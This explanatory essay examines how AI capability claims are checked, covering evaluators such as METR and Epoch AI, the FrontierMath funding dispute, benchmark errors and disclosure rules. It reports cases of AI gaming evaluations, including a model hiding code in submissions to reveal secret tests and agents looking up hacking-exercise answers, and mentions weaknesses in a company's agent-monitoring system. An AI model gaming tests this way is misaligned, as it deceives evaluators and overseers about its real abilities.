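These figures come from social science, where everyone has a lifetime's experience. People have less experience on which to base their intuitions about AI, and those intuitions have been wrong in both directions. Shindel saw the press coverage of Toner-Rodgers's paper but didn't open the paper, because the finding that AI made researchers more productive sounded "reasonable and expected". Some of the world's best forecasters thought the Olympiad gold medal was wildly unlikely.

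### Two ways of being sceptical

Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Such a sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that it has, or confidently announce that progress is about to stop. But they doubt that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly surpass the most capable people at almost everything, and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams knows of no decisive argument for these doubts. He thinks even the best of them show at most that believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

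One of his reasons is that changes that large are rare, so the prediction starts with a low probability. Suppose some new evidence is ten times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. It would move a reader who started at 70% to 96%, but a reader who started at 10% only to 53%. Two careful people can therefore read the same report, agree on how strong its evidence is and still disagree about the conclusion.

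Another essay from 2026, written against credulous AI hype, is mainly about how people read company announcements. It treats the documents that accompany a new model as advertising, though it allows that not everything in them is false. It also objects that few benchmark makers have shown that their tests measure what they claim to, and that enthusiasts ignore negative results. The essay's best evidence is the facts about Mythos and Firefox described earlier. Anthropic published those facts itself, which is a reason not to dismiss such documents as nothing but advertising.

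Both writers accept that language models have improved a great deal, and neither thinks that this alone makes superintelligence imminent. They disagree about what the models' failures show. The second author suspects that current methods have fundamental limits, partly because models often rely on superficial patterns that don't carry over to altered versions of a task. One reader commented that people have confidently predicted such limits for years without much success, and that the author had examined the optimistic evidence more strictly than the pessimistic. That is a fair complaint about the suspected limits, but it doesn't affect the facts about Firefox.

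The second author's questions are more useful for reading a single announcement: what the testers removed, how many different flaws lay behind the successes, and what happened without those flaws. Williams's position is a better guide to forecasts, which no product document can settle. His definition is risky, though, because it identifies responsible sceptics by their general beliefs about AI, and a critic who calls language models parrots can still be right that the answers to a benchmark leaked.

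## Which institutions check capability claims, and how well

Outsiders who can't judge an argument can sometimes rely on an organisation that has tested the system. Five of the best known are METR, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Body | What it mainly tests | Who pays | Access | Can developers hold back its reports? |
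|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Long tasks for AI agents, and the risk of losing control of them | Donors | Often before release | Yes, where a conclusion rests on confidential information |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics and other benchmarks | Donors, AI companies and other clients | Mostly released models, some earlier | It insists on editorial independence, but OpenAI once controlled when it could name its funder |
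| Artificial Analysis | Ability, speed and price | Business customers | Mostly released models | Hardly, if anyone can buy access to the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous skills and safeguards | The British government | Often before release, if the developer agrees | Terms largely unpublished |
| CAISI | Dangerous skills, security and foreign models | The American government | By agreement, or by downloading the model | Terms largely unpublished |

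### What independence means in practice

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need developers' money soon, though it does need their cooperation.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let METR see the model's private reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. In exchange, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.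 METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and these companies could likewise decide which of their non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR was frank about the result, too. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, for example, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. Its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

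| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

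METR has a good record of publicising the weaknesses in its own work. It corrected its graph in March, and its staff have warned people not to read too much into single points. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to Joel Becker of METR, adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR also finds developers' mistakes. In October it described several weaknesses that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

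Artificial Analysis is a private company that sells research and testing to businesses, including AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. But it can test a released model without asking permission. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis tested the public version and found it did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1, the model Shumer said he had built it from. A private version that Shumer then provided did better, but still fell short of his claims.

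The two government institutes concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so they are less useful for checking a claim that AI can diagnose patients. They depend on voluntary agreements to test American models before release. Both have caught errors in tests. The British institute found the refusals marked as failures, mentioned earlier, and CAISI reported that agents had looked up solutions to its hacking exercises online.

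CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek well below American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as a triumph for American AI. The measurements may be sound, but the government wanted this result, so it would be more credible if a body without that interest confirmed it.

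These organisations are also connected to each other. METR lists the UK institute among its funders, and Epoch AI lists METR and a British government department among its clients. Two favourable reports may therefore be slightly less independent than they look, though a shared funder is a much smaller problem than a shared dataset.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. According to Fortune (2025), the problems were supposed to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have seen them in training. Models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%.

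On the same day, Epoch released a version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January a contractor on the project complained about this on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told contributors to take great care with the problems and not even email about them. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

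Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying until around the time of o3's launch. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark and said the company had agreed verbally not to train on it. Commenters urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing, and one of the contributors asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it.

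Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the full terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, but Epoch had told only some of them.

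Besiroglu had cited the held-out set as a safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised the muddled messages and was certain OpenAI would never allow such a test.

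Epoch published its own result on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 to the public. The result was about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. This can explain only part of the gap, because Epoch's score amounts to about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180 problems, the score on those would have been 16%. The models also differed. BusinessGhana quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on a different benchmark, as saying that the released model was "a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from settings that used a great deal of computing, and its published results included a lower score close to Epoch's.

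So OpenAI's number was probably real, but it didn't describe the product people could buy four months later.

### Which suspicions were justified

Critics worried most that OpenAI had trained on the problems. If it had, its models should do better on problems whose solutions it had seen than on those it hadn't. Epoch has since made this comparison for two later models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and on both tiers the last column counts problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have:

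| Model | Problems | Solved, if OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. The model did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, the reverse of what memorisation would produce, although those problems may have been easier. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the Tiers 1–3 score was 10 points higher on the 237 problems OpenAI had solutions to than on the 53 it lacked solutions to, as critics would expect. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but a moderate advantage can't be ruled out. The comparison also isn't direct evidence about o3, which is more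 than a year older.

Some commenters had the subtler worry that OpenAI would use the benchmark to decide which of its experimental models were improving. A held-out set wouldn't necessarily reveal this. If a company picks training methods by testing them on FrontierMath, its models may become better at mathematics in general and do equally well on problems they have never seen. The high score would then be genuine, but OpenAI would have had a useful research tool that its competitors lacked.

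| Suspicion | What is now known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI secretly paid for the benchmark and could see most of it | True |
| Epoch had left contributors in the dark | True of many of them, as Epoch admitted |
| The 25% score did not describe the o3 that customers would get | True |
| OpenAI would prevent an independent test | False for the released model; Epoch did not test the December version |
| OpenAI trained on the problems | No direct evidence, and weak evidence against it for later models |
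| OpenAI used the problems to guide its research | Unresolved |

### The errors that the argument missed

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark contained errors. In May 2026, it posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, six times the first estimate.

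Errors like these usually lower scores, so they matter most for claims about what AI can't do. Before the review, Epoch AI had estimated that models of GPT-5's generation could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, so some problems that looked too hard for AI were probably wrong.

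Epoch deserves credit for publishing this, since it makes the benchmark's earlier results look worse. It also lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so the company that critics expected to exploit the benchmark seems to have helped pay for its repair. Epoch's other commercial work gives some reassurance as well. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4. (That score may have been too low, because network errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these as wrong.)

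Epoch, a non-profit research group, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in good news about AI. Most of its money, however, comes from donors. The largest, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022.

### Scores that changed overnight

Journalists can also check claims, especially when they compare documents instead of repeating announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, looked at archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Astra's listed rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 went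 from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%.

After Epoch's corrections, Tier 4 had 41 private problems, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40. Fable's score fell from 36 problems to 32, then rose to 34. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and the exact set-up. That could explain a change of one or two problems, but the drop of four was nearly 10 percentage points and doubled Astra's apparent lead. Two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark also rose, so not every change helped OpenAI.

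Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the change in the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of questions. If there were 100, errors fell from about four to two, which could easily be chance. If there were 10,000, errors fell from 420 to 200, and something about the test or the model must have changed.

Forlini's article is a good example of what journalism can do, but it was possible only because the Internet Archive had saved the earlier versions and someone decided to compare them. A year earlier, the same publication had helped spread the mistaken claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

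### Checklists, cards and logs

Reuel also helped create BetterBench, a list of 46 good practices for designing, running, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. Her team turned the practices into a checklist for people who create benchmarks. In her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), she said that almost all the benchmarks her team examined failed to distinguish real differences from noise.

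Anyone who followed the checklist's advice on documentation would have reported the number of questions in the hallucination test. But the checklist is for benchmark makers, and companies can still misdescribe a score from a good benchmark. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators wanted to study how people can supervise AI, but Anthropic and other companies present scores on it as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning".

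Jo and Wilson, whose equations for test scores appeared earlier, propose an Evaluation Card for whoever reports a result. It asks them to explain:

- what a higher score is supposed to mean
- whether the tasks draw on different skills
- which conditions they varied and which they held fixed
- whether the conclusion survives under other reasonable assumptions

The third entry would have helped with o3, because OpenAI would have had to report how much computing the model used to score 25%. The first would have shown that a claim about graduate-level reasoning was inferred from multiple-choice questions. But the card has no entry for who paid for the test or who had seen the questions, so OpenAI and Epoch could have completed it without revealing their arrangement.

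Jo and Wilson consider the objection that developers need quick, simple scores to improve their models, and that careful definitions would slow them down. They reply that a rough score is fine for that purpose, but that its unstated assumptions matter once somebody uses it to make a public claim. This seems right, because readers of an announcement may never discover that they misread a score, as an engineer will when the next model disappoints.

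Published run logs have the best record of catching errors, as with the agents that copied answers and the faulty airline tasks, but somebody has to read them. Epoch publishes logs for FrontierMath's few public problems. One of these problems had a mistake in its wording, and several models lost the mark despite correctly answering the question as written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the mistake was fixed in January 2026, nearly 11 months after the date of that public set. Logs for the private problems would reveal the questions, so Epoch can share them only with trusted reviewers.

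There is little evidence about how many people use these tools. Reuel said benchmark creators had widely adopted the BetterBench checklist, but gave no figures. The Evaluation Card dates only from 2026. SWE-bench's leaderboard and Epoch, among others, publish at least some of their logs, but nobody seems to have counted how many results come with logs.

### Peer review and preprints

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to assess a paper before publishing it. Reviewers can spot a missing comparison or an overstated conclusion, but they rarely rerun experiments, and leading conferences have accepted hundreds of benchmarks without margins of error. Review can also take months, and a company may have replaced the model by then.

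Most AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check that a submission is suitable but do not review its findings. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the limit as a temporary measure needed to deal with a very large number of submissions.

The cap may give moderators more time for each paper, but it limits only the number of submissions, not the errors in them. Aidan Toner-Rodgers misled two eminent economists with a single submission. The cap could also delay a critic who wants to publish several short rebuttals.

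ArXiv is most useful to outsiders because it keeps a public record of every version of a paper. The contractor used this record to show that Epoch first thanked the company on the day OpenAI announced o3.

### Betting on replication

Some researchers have tried to find out which studies are reliable by letting other researchers bet on the results of repeat experiments. The bettors trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a new experiment confirms the original finding and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance of confirmation.

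In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate. Replication results for 41 of them were ready in time for the analysis, and only 16 of those had replicated. The markets predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes correctly, or 71%, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders beforehand. This was a modest improvement over predicting failure every time, which would have been right for 25 of the 41, or 61%.

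Prediction markets did better in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments* (Camerer et al., 2018), which repeated 21 experiments from papers in *Nature* and *Science* and replicated 13. The markets correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes (86%), whereas always predicting success would have been right 62% of the time. With so few studies, though, the 95% interval for the markets' accuracy runs from about 65% to 95%.

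Markets like these could work for AI claims that somebody has agreed to test. During the FrontierMath dispute, a LessWrong commenter proposed one on whether o3 would do as well on the held-out problems. A market needs a clear question, informed traders and a test that will take place, but often there is no such test. Nobody could have settled a bet about Google's AI-built operating system without its prompt, code and logs. Traders who know a company's unpublished results could also profit from them. Their trades would make the price more accurate but might break the law or their contracts.

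No study seems to have measured whether replication markets, peer review, journalism or reporting checklists make outsiders better at judging AI claims. Evidence from psychology shows that researchers can often predict which experiments in their own field will replicate, but not that seeing a replication market's price or reading a checklist would help the public judge an AI system. An experiment could test this by asking people to judge old AI claims whose outcomes are known, with or without each kind of information.

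### Whether governments should require more

Voluntary checks are weak because companies can refuse them. One remedy is a rule, meant to inform the public, that could require any company advertising a score to disclose which version of the model it tested, how much computing it used, how many versions and attempts it made, who funded the test and who had seen the questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested a smaller step to Forlini, a norm that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

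Existing laws serve purposes other than checking capability claims. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary is too general to show whether the data included a particular test question. Much of the technical documentation goes only to regulators. As Reuel notes, the Act also treats benchmark results as one sign that a model poses a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra obligations. A company might then want a low score, so readers would need to check for poor elicitation as well as inflated results.

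Companies object that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or leak test questions, and that small developers would struggle with the paperwork. These are good objections to publishing every log, but not to stating in one sentence who paid. A more serious problem is that companies may comply by publishing hundreds of pages that nobody reads. Disclosure also can't reveal what whoever is disclosing doesn't know. It would have revealed FrontierMath's funding from the start, but not that 42% of the problems needed attention, because Epoch itself didn't know.

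Government testing could go further, because a law can give inspectors access that METR has to negotiate. Inspectors with a legal right to enter and publish wouldn't need to worry about losing access to the next model after a harsh report. But governments have their own interests, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek showed, and may keep results secret for security reasons. A test written into law may also be obsolete before inspectors use it. These objections are weaker if the law guarantees access without prescribing the test, and lets inspectors publish without approval from the company or a minister.
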